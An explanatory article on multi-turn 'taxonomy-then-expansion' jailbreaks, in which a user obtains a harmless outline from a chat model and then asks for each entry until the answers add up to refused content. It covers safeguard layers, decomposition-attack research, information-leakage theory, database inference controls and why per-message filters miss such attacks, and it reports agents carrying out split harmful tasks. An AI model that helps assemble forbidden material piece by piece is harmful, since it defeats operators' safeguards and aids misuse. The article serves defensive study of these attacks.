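# Taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreaks and how they are detected

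## What a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak is

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. A chat model is a language model that answers a user's messages. The companies that offer chat models forbid some uses, such as getting help with making weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a way to get forbidden help from a model using only the messages a user can send. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, similarly defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that aim to get around a model's refusal training.

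In a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak, the user first gets a harmless outline or classification of a subject from the model, then asks it to fill in the entries until the answers together contain what it would have refused to give all at once. Each message may look ordinary, so stopping the attack depends on how much of the conversation each safeguard reads.

### The safeguards around a deployed model

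Developers seldom rely on a single safeguard. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that the failure of one does less harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the company's layers as the model's learned refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. A chat user's forbidden request can therefore fail at four points.

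One layer is the model itself, which the developer trains by rewarding it for declining forbidden requests and answering permitted ones. A chat model computes each answer from the whole conversation, including the new message, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion. Developers often measure this layer separately. OpenAI, for example, tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect it in production, so the reported figures don't measure the resistance of the full service.

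A check on the request examines what the user sends. The simplest kind is a request-level filter, which judges a single user message without the conversation around it. The filter often uses a guard model, a separate model that labels messages or answers as safe or unsafe but does not reply to the user. In a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes a guard model as a classifier that decides whether content is safe and, if it is not, names the policy it breaks.

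A guard model can also check the answer, and this works better when it sees the request too. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system of this type checked requests and answers separately. Attackers got past it by having the model disguise its wording, so that the answer looked harmless without the request. The newer system checks the answer together with the request, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests by people trying to break the system. When a check finds a violation, ChatGPT typically warns the user or blocks the answer, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions that steer the model's answer and, in a narrow set of cases, stopping the answer entirely.

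Action against accounts usually comes later and uses the most information. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag an account or conversation, then trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. The company can close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns that appear only in aggregate. It uses this method when the model operates a computer and when it suspects cyber misuse. What a company learns about an account can also change the other layers. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests and gives its monitoring systems more context.

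### The outline and its expansion

In the simplest case, a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak takes several turns of one session. A turn is one user message and the model's answer to it, and a session is one continuous conversation with its own history.

In a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak, the user first asks for an outline, such as the main categories of a subject, the chapters of a handbook or the phases of a process. The model answers in general terms that could appear in an encyclopedia and reveals nothing restricted. The user then asks for the content under each entry, and the answers grow more specific over the following turns. By the end, the session contains a document that the user never requested as a whole.

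A taxonomy-then-expansion conversation is a jailbreak only if the model would have refused a direct request for the whole and its answers together supply it. Many conversations have the same shape but are not jailbreaks, because they never involve forbidden material. The definition does not depend on the user's intent. Someone who set out to extract forbidden material and someone who drifted towards it out of curiosity can leave the same transcript, and a safeguard has to rely mostly on the transcript.

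Slow extraction of this kind matters most where one answer would not be enough to do harm. In its threat model for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer of safeguards. If this is right, conversations in which small disclosures accumulate deserve the most attention.

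The name "taxonomy-then-expansion" describes the two stages and does not appear to be an established technical term. Researchers would normally classify these conversations as multi-turn jailbreaks, a much broader category.

### Between escalation and decomposition

A taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak combines two older ideas, escalation and decomposition. Escalation moves a conversation in steps from permitted towards forbidden content. In a pure case, the last request is the dangerous one and the earlier turns prepare for it. A decomposition attack splits a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless, so no part need be more sensitive than the others, and the harm comes from combining them. In a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak, the model splits the task for the user by writing an outline, and the user escalates by asking for more and more detail under each heading. A safeguard that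 checks only for a rise in sensitivity may detect little if the detail is spread evenly over the entries.

The most recent survey of the wider field of multi-turn jailbreaking is *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026). The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", the computer-security term for a paper that organizes existing work. The survey's literature search, last updated on 10 August 2026, found 45 methods. *SoK* counts a method only if it involves at least two messages with the model's answers to them, or several conversations that the attacker coordinates. It excludes single messages that contain an invented dialogue.

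They sort the methods by four ways the attacker can organize harmful intent over the interaction. In dialogue escalation, earlier turns shape the context so that a later request seems justified. In strategy refinement, the attacker typically keeps the same target and plans or revises the route towards it. In trajectory branching, the attacker runs several related lines of conversation towards one target and uses the results of one to guide the others. In session splitting, the attacker divides the target among isolated sessions, each with a harmless-looking share, and combines the answers afterwards. The four can overlap, and a method receives every label its procedure depends on. The reviewers independently agreed on the labels for 40 of the 45 methods and settled the other five by discussion, so the categories are reasonably clear, though not sharply separated.

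Taxonomy-then-expansion is not named among these classes, but most of it belongs under dialogue escalation. Li and colleagues use that term broadly, to cover conversations that break a forbidden goal into harmless-looking questions within one dialogue and conversations that use earlier turns to change how a later request reads. An outline does both, because it supplies the questions and makes each one look like the next piece of work already under way. The attack also involves strategy refinement when the attacker follows a staged plan or changes course after a refusal, and session splitting when the user carries the outline into fresh sessions and asks for one entry in each. It would involve trajectory branching only if an attacker pursued several outlines at once and used the results of one to steer the rest.

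The classification has a practical use, because the way an attacker organizes the intent determines where a defender can see it. Li and colleagues call the amount that a safeguard sees its observation scope, and distinguish three:

- at turn level, the safeguard inspects the current message, the current answer or their immediate context;
- at session level, it inspects the full history of one session;
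- at cross-session level, it can link several sessions, or several branches of a conversation, and analyse them jointly.

A request-level filter checks one turn at a time, while reviewers who study an account's behaviour over time work across sessions. If a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak stays within one session, examining that session is enough to find both the outline and the completed entries. But a safeguard must be able to link sessions to gather the same evidence when the user spreads the entries over several of them. OpenAI's threat model for cyber misuse includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

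A conversation monitor is a safeguard that judges the history of a session as a whole. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier evidence and updates it, within a session or across sessions. Both can run during the conversation. Li and colleagues point out that a monitor can revise its assessment after each turn and flag the conversation for review once the evidence crosses a threshold the operator has set.

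Researchers need a separate instrument to establish whether an attack worked, since a monitor can miss a success and can also raise an alarm over a failure. They call this instrument a judge. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the judge finds that the model gave forbidden content. In the formulation of Li and colleagues, whose own experiments cover only dialogue escalation and strategy refinement, the judge gives the output at turn *t* a score *s<sub>t</sub>*, and the attack succeeds if

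*s<sub>t</sub>* ≥ *τ* for some turn *t* ≤ *N*,

where *τ* is a threshold fixed in advance and *N* is the number of turns the attacker may use. A laxer threshold or a larger *N* can therefore raise the rate without any change in the model. Two published rates are hard to compare unless the judge, the threshold and the budget of turns match.

### Why banning outlines is no remedy

People have ordinary reasons to ask a chat model for an outline and then for each section in turn. A student may be planning an essay, a teacher dividing a subject into lessons, or a safety officer sorting workplace hazards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists document creation and multi-step research among the model's strengths, and such work commonly proceeds from a plan to its parts. The subject of a request also doesn't always distinguish harmless users from harmful ones. The safety officer,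 for example, asks about dangerous substances because people have to handle them.

Stopping such users raises a safeguard's false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The safeguard can still have excellent recall, the share of harmful conversations that it flags. For example, a filter that blocked every request for an outline would catch every attack that opens with one, but it would be close to useless as a product.

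Operators seem to tolerate few refusals of harmless queries, judging by Anthropic's figures. The company's first generation of classifiers raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic counted as a drawback. The successor refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries during one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If, for illustration, one harmless query in a hundred asked for an outline or for the content of an entry, a ban on both would refuse 1 per cent of harmless queries, twenty times the successor's rate. The true share of such queries may well be higher.

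A narrower ban on outlines alone would also be easy to get around, because a user could copy a textbook's table of contents and ask about each entry. To prevent this, the operator would have to refuse follow-up questions about the parts of a subject, which are a large part of what people use a chat model for. Even checks that look for actual misuse can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop such work, including defensive cybersecurity. A rule against outlines would add to that disruption without helping the operator judge how specific the answers have become or what they amount to together.

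## How permitted answers add up to restricted content

A user can assemble forbidden material from answers that a service is right to give one at a time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the condition formally. They write *h* for the harmful goal and *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q<sub>k</sub>* for the requests into which the user splits it. In a decomposition attack,

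*q*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *q<sub>k</sub>* ⊨ *h*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* ⊭ *h* for every *i* from 1 to *k*,

where ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". The requests accomplish the goal together, and no single one accomplishes it alone.

This condition does not ensure that the parts are harmless in themselves, since a request can fall short of *h* and still be forbidden. It also does not account for what the user already knew. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, address both problems by counting a task only if the service refuses it when asked directly, the attacker's own model cannot complete it unaided, and a filter that sees any one part alone should allow that part. Each task needs a fixed set of pieces, and a ledger records which ones the attacker has received. The attack succeeds when the ledger contains the whole set, so receiving the same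 piece again makes no difference. Their 91 test tasks need 365 pieces in all, and they assembled 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a forbidden text as *w* = *S*({*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>n</sub>*}), where the *e<sub>i</sub>* are permitted parts and *S* is the structure that joins them. To divide the task this way, the user must know *S* and what to ask for. The paper counts this as a practical limit on such attacks, but notes that the user may be able to learn the structure from the model. Asking the model for an outline is one way to do so.

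Dividing a restricted text into parts helps an attacker only if the structure reveals little restricted content and the parts tell the attacker something new. Dividing it into letters does not help, because a model may print any letter, but a user who knows which letters to put in which order already has the text. An outline usually works, because its headings are general and the detail comes later. The headings of a good outline also overlap little and together cover the subject. This helps a student, and it also lets an attacker combine the answers under them with little repetition and few gaps.

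### A treasure hunt with 1,024 hiding places

Suppose an assistant helps players in a treasure hunt on an island. The organisers have hidden a prize in one of 1,024 places. The assistant may discuss clues but must not reveal where the prize is. Five features describe each place: the quarter of the island, the terrain, the nearest landmark, the type of hiding spot and the colour of the marker. Each feature has four possible values, and each of the 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 combinations matches exactly one place.

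A bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 places to one, so revealing the location provides 10 bits. An answer that names one feature leaves a quarter of the places, so it provides 2 bits. A filter checks each answer and blocks any that provides 3 bits or more. It therefore blocks the answer to the direct question, which provides 10 bits, and the answer to a question about two features at once, which provides 4.

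The player first asks what kinds of clue describe a hiding place, and the assistant lists the five features. The same list applies to all 1,024 places, so it gives no information about where the prize is. But the player now knows which questions to ask and that five will be enough. The player then asks about each feature of the prize's hiding place, one by one.

| Expansion | Bits in the answer | Running total | Places left |
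|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the island | 2 | 2 | 256 |
| Terrain | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Nearest landmark | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Type of hiding spot | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Colour of the marker | 2 | 10 | 1 |

All five answers pass the filter, and together they identify the place. Their bits of information add up because the features are independent, so knowing the terrain doesn't change how likely each landmark is.

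Lowering the filter's limit would make the conversation longer but wouldn't prevent the result. If the assistant could give only yes-or-no answers worth 1 bit each, ten answers would still locate the prize. Glukhov and colleagues argue more generally in their 2023 paper that a service limited to two different outputs can, in the worst case, still leak any text bit by bit, if the model follows instructions for encoding the text and nothing blocks those instructions.

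A check on the running total that stops the conversation at 6 bits would instead act at the third expansion, with 16 places left. If it calculated the total before releasing the third answer and withheld that answer, 64 would remain. Conversation monitors try to do something similar for real dialogues, where no table lists the bits each answer reveals. The right limit depends on what the user can do with the remaining possibilities. A player with a free afternoon could dig in all 16 places, so a limit of 6 bits may be too high.

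### Measuring what a user can infer

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, base a theory of safety on this kind of accumulation. They distinguish a security adversary, who tries to make the model produce an output from a forbidden set, from an inferential adversary, who tries to become more confident of a forbidden answer and can use any output that helps. They class multi-turn jailbreaks as security attacks because these still end in a forbidden output that a check on answers could catch. A taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak can be either type. A check on answers can catch it if the text under one heading is forbidden in itself, but not if only the collection is forbidden.

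Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the attacker's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange:

leakage = *p*<sub>after</sub> × log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>).

The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final confidence gives the first rise a score of about 2.9 and the second about 0.03, using base-2 logarithms.

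For the treasure hunt, the same formula gives a leakage of 0.008 after the first expansion, then 0.06, 0.38, 2 and 10 after the next four. After three expansions the player has 6 of the 10 bits, but leakage is only 0.38 because the player still has just a 1-in-16 chance of guessing the right place. A check set to stop the conversation at a leakage of 1 would do so at the fourth expansion, when four places remain. This measure suits secrets that are useful only when the user is nearly certain of them. If a shortlist is already harmful, counting bits gives an earlier warning.

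Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, keeping 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry that a guard model had labelled unsafe. A small model questioned a larger one indirectly, and they recorded how the small model's confidence in the correct option changed. In biology, with one of the two small models they tried, average leakage was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an established jailbreak method, and the guard model raised 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15. The indirect questions leaked more in all four comparisons, although one of the differences was not statistically significant. The test makes inference easier than it would often be in practice, because the small model was given the possible answers and only had to choose. The large model also dated from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current services.

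The theory's safety guarantee is a limit on average leakage. A safeguard meets it if leakage stays below a chosen limit after *k* questions, whichever questions the user asks and whichever user in a specified collection asks them. Nobody can check every combination of questions, so Glukhov and colleagues derive the total from a limit *ε* on each single answer:

leakage from *k* answers ≤ *kε* + *D*.

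The term *D* measures how much the answers depend on one another once the secret is fixed. It is zero for the five features. But suppose the assistant gave the terrain in a randomly chosen code in one answer and the key in another. Either answer alone would leave all 1,024 places equally likely, but together they would reveal 2 bits. A limit on each answer separately would miss this, but *D* accounts for it.

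The choice of users matters just as much. For a player who starts with 1,024 places, each of the five answers leaks only 0.008 on its own, which adds up to 0.04, yet the five together leak 10. The bound holds here only if the collection of users includes a player who already knows four features. The fifth answer leaks 2 to that player, and five times 2 is 10. A provider therefore has to set the limit for the best-informed user it wants to stop. If it tests answers only on people who know nothing, it will underestimate how much the answers leak later in a conversation.

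Glukhov and colleagues then describe a randomised safeguard that meets the limit. It returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a harmless reply, such as an empty message. The value of *t* is *ε* divided by the most a single answer can leak, capped at 1. If harmless users get nothing from empty messages, the expected usefulness of the service falls to *t* times its original level. In the treasure hunt, suppose no answer can leak more than 2 and the organisers want a total below 6. For five questions, *ε* is 1.2 and *t* is 0.6, so the assistant leaves four answers in ten blank on average. For fifty questions, *t* falls to 0.06. Asking again after a blank counts as another question, so the organisers cannot assume that players will stop at five.

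A more general theorem caps what a harmless user can learn about their own question under any safeguard that meets the limit on single answers. The cap is *ε* plus two allowances, one for whatever the answer to the forbidden question would leave unknown about the harmless one, and one for information that points the attacker towards permitted conclusions. A player who asks about the island's history loses little, because the prize's location reveals nothing about it, while a player who innocently wants to know the prize's terrain loses a great deal, because the location determines the terrain. Glukhov and colleagues call the trade-off inevitable, and the theorem supports this for questions that overlap with the forbidden one, but it doesn't imply that a service has to become worse at everything.

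Using the guarantee in practice would require a list of forbidden questions and their answers, a description of every relevant user's prior beliefs, and the worst-case leakage over all possible inputs. It would also require a harmless reply that reveals nothing, because a refusal given only when the player guesses correctly would reveal the place as surely as an answer. Pramod and colleagues add that nobody can know all harmful goals in advance, so any list of them is incomplete. The theory is better read as an explanation of why the guarantee involves a trade-off than as a product specification.

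Some defences harm ordinary performance more than others. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies groups of AI agents in which each agent holds harmless fragments of a private fact. Having each agent reason about what a questioner might be after reduced leakage but noticeably harmed ordinary performance. Having the agents decide jointly how to respond gave a better balance between preventing leaks and preserving performance.

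### Databases and classified compilations

Computer scientists encountered this problem decades earlier in statistical databases, which are meant to publish totals and averages without exposing individuals. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which restrict who may read which data, from inference controls, which stop a questioner from deducing confidential facts by combining a sequence of answers. *Secure Databases* (1979) explains that the distinction is needed because even sophisticated access controls did not account for information already given out.

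Subtracting one permitted answer from another can reveal restricted information. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, a 1983 survey by Denning and Schlorer, gives the example of a department with one female professor. Anyone who learns the total salary of all the department's professors and the total for the men can work out hers.

A database can leak individual records even if it refuses questions about very small groups and about very large ones, which isolate a small group when subtracted from the whole. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows this with an example database that holds 12 people and answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four women other than the computer science professor earn $75,000. Both questions are allowed, and the difference is the professor's salary, $15,000. The paper proves that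 nearly all databases permit such combinations, even under much stricter size limits. Limits tight enough to prevent the general method would ruin the database as a source of statistics, and individual records could still leak.

Denning and Schlorer divide the controls that restrict answers into three kinds. Memoryless controls evaluate each question without a record of earlier ones, as a request-level filter does. Audit-based controls keep that record and check whether the new answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose someone. A priori controls fix a safe set of answers before anyone asks a question. One audit-based control limited how much the groups in different questions could overlap, which prevented subtraction attacks but also blocked most statistical work. Another stored a compact record of everything a user could deduce from earlier sums. It detected when a new answer would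 reveal one person's exact value, and it was fast enough for small databases. However, it did not catch approximate disclosure, and the order of the questions affected which harmless answers it refused.

That audit could work because sums obey linear equations, so a computer can determine what can be deduced from them. No comparable procedure exists for prose. Adding noise also works poorly in a chat service. A census user can tolerate a small random error in a total, and the error protects the individuals counted in it. But harmless users and attackers often want the same sentence from a chat service, so an error that makes it useless to attackers also makes it useless to everyone else.

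Governments face a similar problem when they classify documents. A United States federal regulation, *§ 1203.302*, allows a compilation of unclassified items to be classified when it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on American secrecy practice whose text first appeared in 1992, observes that it might seem obvious that compilations of unclassified items should not be classified. Under the regulation, length alone is no reason to restrict a document. Someone reviewing a long chat transcript could likewise ask what the answers reveal together that no single answer did.

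The regulation covers existing items gathered into one document, which an official can mark as secret. The transcript of a single session is such a document, but the service has no such document when the user spreads the entries over several accounts. Officials can also classify one of the items so that the rest stay harmless, much as census agencies suppress extra cells in a table to protect a sensitive one. In the treasure hunt, keeping the marker's colour secret would always leave four possible places. But it would also withhold the colour from everyone with an innocent interest in it, including players who had asked about nothing else.

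*MosaicLeaks* (2026) applies the term "mosaic effect", which it traces to a 2005 work by Pozen, to AI agents that search the web while working with a company's private documents. Someone who sees only the searches can piece together private facts, and agents built on six open models often leaked information this way. Combining pieces of information can therefore cause harm even when nobody has planned the questions that reveal them.

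### Why real answers do not add like bits

The treasure hunt example assumes five separate answers that are equally valuable and all true. In real conversations, answers can overlap, differ in value or be false, and not all of these differences help the defender.

Overlap between answers usually reduces the total information disclosed. If a player asks about the terrain and then about the plants around the prize, the second answer may add little. A safeguard that counted both in full would stop harmless users who asked for clarification. *PlanTwin* (2026), a system that limits what a remote AI planner learns about private objects, counts only the new information in each answer. It weights each type of detail and blocks any disclosure that would take an object's total over its limit. *PlanTwin* describes this as a concrete local rule and does not claim a full information-theoretic guarantee.

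Repeated questions can also increase what leaks. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) tested firms that disguised their prices and costs before asking a language model about them. When each of up to 16 linked questions used a new disguise, an observer recovered more of the numbers as the questions accumulated. When every question used the same disguise, recovery stayed near the level for a single question. This comparison used 60 firms, with margins of about 10 percentage points either way, and the researchers repeated it on all 250 of their test firms. The explanation is the one Denning and Schlorer gave for databases, where a user can average different noisy answers to the same question to estimate the true value. For the same reason, an assistant that gives a different vague answer each time leaks more than one that repeats the same vague answer.

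Answers also differ in how much they disclose, so the number of completed headings is a poor measure of the total. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed private values through 970 conversations among AI agents. Of 311 first-time disclosures, 188 came between the first and third turns, only 35 between the third and tenth, and another 69 between the tenth and twentieth, so a quiet stretch did not mean that disclosure was over. Restricted technical knowledge may emerge at a different pace from the private values in this study. The form of an answer also matters. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports that showing users the model's reasoning or its numerical scores for possible next words adds roughly half a bit per query.

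Finally, answers may be wrong. If the assistant names each feature correctly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three values at random, each answer provides slightly less than 1 bit of information instead of 2. The chance that all five answers are correct is about 33 per cent. That chance rises to 77 per cent if each answer is 95 per cent accurate, and to 95 per cent if each is 99 per cent accurate. Sun and colleagues allow for errors by reporting two kinds of success. Abstract success means that the attacker received an answer to every necessary request. Realized success requires each answer to pass its own test and the assembled result to pass an overall test.

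Counting abstract success may overestimate the danger from a weak model, but the overestimate shrinks as models improve. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) gives a conditional proof that compares a deployed model with an ideal one that has perfectly learned the distribution of answers in its training data. If the ideal model's answers to permitted questions would support a forbidden reconstruction, the gap in risk between the two models is limited by how much worse the deployed model answers those same questions. Better answers to permitted questions can therefore make the assembled result more dangerous, even if the model refuses direct requests as firmly as before.

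## Why filters that judge one request at a time miss it

A request-level filter can let through every message of a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak for three reasons. A message may leave out its subject, so the filter lacks the context to judge it. The answers may be harmful only in combination. Or the filter may score a message as mildly suspicious but below the threshold the operator chose to avoid blocking ordinary users, which is the only case where a stricter filter helps.

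Some developers deliberately limit a safety check to one message. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guide to Amazon's cloud service, explains how to mark the latest message so that the safety checks assess it and skip most other text. Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, which documents a toolkit for building AI agents, lists the same restriction as an option that is off by default. The stated benefits are better performance and lower cost in long conversations. The restriction can also be a defect. Drupal's *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an issue report for website software, describes two plugins that receive the full chat history but check only the last message. The check in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reads up to ten turns by default, but developers can reduce this to one.

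In the AWS documentation's example, a user asks for two pop songs and then for two heavy metal songs. The check ignores the first request, which does no harm here because the second is complete in itself. If the user had instead asked for "two more like those", the check could not have identified the genre.

### The treasure hunt as the filter sees it

Suppose the organisers of the treasure hunt put a filter in front of their assistant that checks each message separately. It blocks any message that asks where the prize is or asks about more than one feature of the hiding place.

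Another player asks what kinds of clue describe a hiding place. The filter rightly allows this harmless question, and the assistant replies with a numbered list of the five features. The player asks for the first item as it applies to the prize, then writes only "And the second?", "The third?", and so on. The assistant has the whole conversation as context, so it answers "And the second?" by describing the terrain. The filter receives only those three words, which could just as easily refer to the second verse of a song or the second step of a recipe.

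A more talkative player writes "What is the terrain around the prize?" The filter can interpret this message without any earlier context, but it still lets it through because the organisers allow questions about a single feature. Even if the filter could also work out what "And the second?" means, it would allow that message for the same reason, and the five answers together would still reveal the location.

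Suppose the organisers filter questions about the terrain. If 1,000 players send the same question and ten of them go on to collect all five features, then at any threshold the filter either lets the ten through or blocks the other 990. When attackers and ordinary users send identical messages, the filter's recall on those messages equals its false positive rate.

### Messages without a subject

The filter lacks the context to resolve what linguists call coreference and ellipsis. *Active Learning and Multi-label Classification for Ellipsis and Coreference Detection* (2022) calls a dialogue turn incomplete if nobody can understand it without the conversation history. A coreference is an expression that refers to something mentioned earlier, such as "the second". An ellipsis is whatever is still missing once the coreferences have been replaced. "And the second?" contains both, since replacing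 "the second" gives "And the terrain?", which still leaves out whose terrain it is.

Vague follow-up messages are common in harmless conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied 350 real conversations of five to ten turns and had a language model classify each user message after the first. Only 36.4 per cent were new requests that made sense alone. Another 30.5 per cent gave concrete feedback on something earlier, such as asking for code in a different programming language, and 33.1 per cent referred back without concrete feedback. The sample is mostly English, covers six broad topics and leaves out short conversations, so the shares for all traffic may differ. Even so, a filter that treated every vague follow-up as suspect would probably disrupt much ordinary use.

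Lowering the threshold doesn't help with these messages either. The filter scores each message without the list it refers to, so "And the second?" gets the same score whether the list contains something dangerous or cake recipes.

Giving the filter the previous exchange as well would resolve many references. Huang and colleagues found that models often answered about as well with only the latest exchange as with the full history. But one previous exchange is not enough when the user expands an outline one item at a time. By the time the user asks for the fifth item, the outline is five exchanges back, and the latest exchange shows only the fourth item. A filter might guess the general subject from that item, but it would still lack the outline that connects the requests.

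A model that can read the earlier turns may still misjudge a request. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested five open models on questions whose harmful subject had to be inferred from earlier turns, which the models could see. The attack success rate ranged from 13.9 to 56 per cent.

### Harm that no single request contains

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark for harm that appears only when the parts of a task are combined. It contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to act on files, databases, messaging services and other systems. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft and financial crime. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six, for a total of 1,522.

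The researchers then showed the subtasks to three guard models one at a time, without the full task or the neighbouring subtasks. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3 per cent of them benign, Granite Guardian 4.1 97.0 per cent, and Qwen3Guard 96.5 per cent. A human annotator who checked a random sample of 150 agreed with the guard models in 95 to 99 per cent of cases. By that standard, the labels were reasonable for the individual subtasks, but they did not assess the task as a whole.

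Qwen3Guard, the strictest of the three, flagged only about 53 subtasks on average. Even if each had belonged to a different task, about 200 of the 253 tasks would have had no flagged subtasks.

These percentages don't show how much a filter would miss in natural traffic, because the researchers instructed the splitting model to make the benchmark's subtasks look harmless and used the guard models to check that they did. They observe that a filter readily refuses a step that puts a harmful action and its concrete details in the same instruction, so a careless attacker would probably be easier to catch. Some subtasks also depend on the results of earlier ones, and the guard models weren't given those results. Missing context therefore explains part of what the filters missed, and the benchmark doesn't separate it from harm that appears only when the subtasks are combined.

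Kothamasu and colleagues also ran the tasks on seven agents and cleared the conversation history between subtasks, so each agent's own model had to judge every subtask alone, as a request-level filter does. Six of the seven refused 88 to 96 per cent of the tasks when given them whole, but when the tasks arrived in parts, the same six refused at least one part in only 6 to 17 per cent of tasks. Claude Opus 5's refusal rate fell from 96 to 15 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94 to 17 per cent, in a single run each. Both models are far more capable than a typical guard model, so a more capable request-level filter is unlikely to be enough.

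The six agents completed 43 to 68 per cent of the split tasks, compared with at most 3 per cent of the whole ones. When they failed on a split task, it was usually because they made an error in carrying out the work. Refusals accounted for at most a third of the failures.

The same problem occurs with images. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines picture stories that a user generates over several turns, and concludes that judging one prompt or image is not enough when the hateful meaning is spread across the story.

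A stricter threshold is a poor remedy because the filter already classifies each request correctly. To stop the combination this way, the operator would have to block requests that are acceptable on their own, including those from users with innocent reasons for asking.

### Stricter thresholds and longer word lists

A guard model typically produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold for acting on it. The checks in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* return a number and leave the threshold and the response to the developer. OpenAI advises developers to raise the threshold if harmless but edgy prompts set off its jailbreak check, and to lower it to catch subtler attempts. An expansion request that names its subject and asks for a little too much detail may score just below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch that request, so tuning helps with this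 part of the problem.

There isn't much room for tuning, though, because small error rates add up over a conversation. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its filter intercepted an average of 3.7 to 5.1 per cent of requests in harmless text traffic. If errors were independent, a filter that wrongly stopped 4 per cent of requests would interrupt about a third of harmless conversations with ten user messages. At the 0.05 per cent that Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers, it would interrupt about 0.5 per cent of them. Real errors are not independent, since somebody who asks one edgy question tends to ask several. Fewer conversations would therefore be interrupted than the calculation suggests, but some users would be interrupted repeatedly.

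Developers have made different trade-offs between blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while GradSafe rejected three. *HE-Guardrail* attributes the gap to GradSafe's more permissive rules, which also stopped fewer attacks. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that some, including the ShieldGemma series, wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Only a few came close to balancing the two errors.

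A list of forbidden words is a crude way to make a filter stricter, because it can also block harmless requests. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which programmers use for stopping a computer process. Some trained defences behave much like word lists. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested StruQ, a defence against instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads, on 61 harmless samples. StruQ refused 70 to 71 per cent of the samples that contained trigger words, including a note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files.

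Better training can correct much of this. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) found that a guard model without task-specific training raised far more false alarms when neutral questions contained alarming legal terms. That model flagged 85 of 238 harmless prompts, while the trained system flagged one. But this improvement applies to messages with misleading wording, and the later messages of an expansion may have no revealing wording at all. In the treasure hunt, a blocklist containing "prize" and "hiding place" would block the harmless opening question about clues and let "And the second?" through.

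### A detector that reads the model's gradients

The message may leave a trace inside the model that its wording doesn't show. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with GradSafe, the permissive method from the comparison above.

GradSafe pairs the user's text with a short reply that agrees to help. It then computes the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so the method averages the gradients of known unsafe prompts into a fixed reference and scores new text by its similarity to that reference:

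score(*x*) = cos(*g*(*x*), *g*<sub>unsafe</sub>).

Here *g*(*x*) is the gradient for the text *x*, restricted to the parameters that most clearly separate safe from unsafe prompts. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The method doesn't need the model to write an answer, so it can act before anything harmful appears.

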